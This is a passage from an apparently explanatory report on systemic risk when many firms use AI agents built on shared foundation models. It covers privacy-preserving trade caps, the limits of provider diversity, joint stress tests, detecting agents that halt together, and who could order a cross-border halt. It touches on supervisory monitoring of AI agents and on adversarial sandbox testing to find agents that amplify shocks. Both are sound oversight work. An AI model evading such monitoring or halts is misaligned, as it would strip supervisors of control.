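4. The system adds random noise, so that the published total would look almost the same with or without any particular client.
5. The supervisor compares the total with the threshold and tells the platforms when the cap applies.

Totals can also show how alike the agents are. If each of N clients' trades has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and any two have correlation ρ, their sum S satisfies

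average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

and the effective number of independent agents is N² divided by that average. With a million clients who trade independently, S is typically about 1,000. With ρ = 0.3, it is about 548,000. Random noise with a typical size of 1,000 would hide any one client but barely affect the second figure. The larger the group, the less privacy costs.

In the simulation runs used for this test, a cap based on exact totals reduced the worst-case fall by 41%. With ten million clients, a cap based on totals with noise added for privacy worked equally well, even at the strictest privacy setting. With 100,000 clients at the same setting, the noise triggered the cap on an additional 23.4% of days, and the cap reduced the fall by only 24%.

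The private cap exists only in simulation, and the calculation assumes that the platforms run the cryptography correctly and do not collude with whoever combines the totals. It also uses one total per day, which might be enough to restrain a decline that lasts for weeks but is too slow for a crash like the one on 6 May 2010, when shares collapsed and recovered within half an hour.

### When different models do help

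The finding that more providers do not help applies to selling triggered by shared risk rules. When one provider's model is faulty, having several providers limits how many agents the fault affects, as the false-pessimism experiment in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* showed.

Diversity can matter even more when agents stop, because other providers and staff may be able to absorb a small failure completely. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests an hour, agents handle 800 of them, and staff can take on another 100. If a provider that serves 80% of the agents fails, 640 requests an hour lose their agent, and after three hours the backlog is 1,620. If ten equal providers share the work and one fails, only 80 requests an hour lose their agent, which staff can handle. With ten providers, failures would happen more often, but most would be small enough to absorb.

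Nagaraj and Lee make the strongest case for acting before something goes wrong. They argue that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a shared model, so the financial system has to limit its dependence on any one foundation model. Separating groups of agents changes how far trouble spreads between agents, but a fault in a model they all use still reaches every group. They also expect firms to invest too little in prevention, because each firm pays for its own precautions while others share the benefit. They do not estimate how much dependence would be safe.

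Using more providers does not help when all their models receive the same bad information. In the simulation, a false story that reached every provider caused damage of 1.22%, which varied risk settings, slower sales and the cap together reduced to 0.64%. A different data feed might have prevented the error.

The paper also recommends using diverse models to counter crowding in individual shares, but its results give little support for this. Using more providers changed the largest distortions in single shares by −3% (± 5), even when agents traded boldly. Firms therefore have better reason to use several models to guard against one failing than to make agents disagree in normal times.

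### Testing and watching many firms together

When a firm tests its safeguards on its own, it usually assumes that outside help will be available. Suppose ten hospitals each plan to borrow 20 nurses from the same agency if their AI agents stop, and the agency has 50 nurses. The plan works if one hospital's agents stop, but if the agents at all ten stop at once, the hospitals need 200 nurses, a shortage that a joint test would reveal.

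The Bank of England has run multi-round stress simulations in which financial firms learn what the others have done and respond. Breeden argued that AI makes this kind of exercise more important, and that authorities should treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely than before. The Bank also has a stress test for cyber and operational failures. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was using scenario analysis and simulations to study AI, with a focus on herding. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Breeden rejected the committee's description of the Bank's approach as "wait and see".

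Tests designed for people may miss what is distinctive about AI agents. Hall proposed deliberately searching for scenarios that make an agent behave badly, because neural networks may not respond smoothly to small changes. Firms would put many agents in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and look for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. They would have to repeat the tests because agents can change as they learn or influence one another. Brunnermeier wants stress tests to include a scenario that explicitly accounts for a market full of AI agents. Joint stress tests are in use for firms, but tests of many AI agents together are still limited to simulations and proposals.

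Supervisors also need to detect when agents stop together. The total number of absent agents varies far more when absences are correlated, so a supervisor who received that total every minute would quickly see the difference. Each firm's average would not reveal it. The private totals designed for trades could in principle include halts, refusals and handovers, though this use is untested.

Agents that stop independently on ordinary days may share a limit that they have never reached, so supervisors would need to ask firms about their limits as well as count exits. For selling, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* tested an index that uses the agents' total trading and public prices to forecast the worst-case fall. Its forecasts missed by 0.39 percentage points on average, when the typical fall was 0.87%. That is accurate enough to distinguish dangerous markets from safe ones, but not to set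 a precise threshold. Breeden's more ambitious suggestion, a "digital twin" of the financial system that would simulate how its participants affect one another, is also only a proposal.

### Who could order a halt

A firm can stop its own agents, and Hall would hold the firm's managers responsible if they failed to. An exchange can halt trading on its own market for every kind of trader. Neither can stop agents that serve customers elsewhere through other companies.

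If the company that provides a model also hosts it, the company has the technical ability to cut off every customer in every country within minutes. That would be useful if the model had started to do harm everywhere, but it would also stop every service that depends on the model, including those that were working properly. The provider would have little information about which customers could safely do without the model, and it could not reach copies that firms run on their own computers from downloaded weights.

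Public authorities have more legitimate power but act more slowly. In October 2025 Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank of England would tend to raise any concern about AI first with the firms involved and then with regulators, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That procedure suits a risk that builds over months, but in a crisis that lasts minutes, authorities would have to rely on automatic rules agreed beforehand, such as the market-wide trading halts on American exchanges.

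International arrangements are less developed. On 10 June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. A week later, the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities further. Breeden called for countries to build international cooperation before a crisis forces them to. The FSB can recommend practices but cannot order a company to stop its agents, so stopping agents across borders would currently require national authorities, exchanges and model providers to all agree to act.

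Any such agreement would also have to cover how agents restart. If they all restarted at once with the same limits, the same conditions could stop them again. Authorities could restart agents in groups and check the service after each group, but someone would have to decide which customers wait longest.
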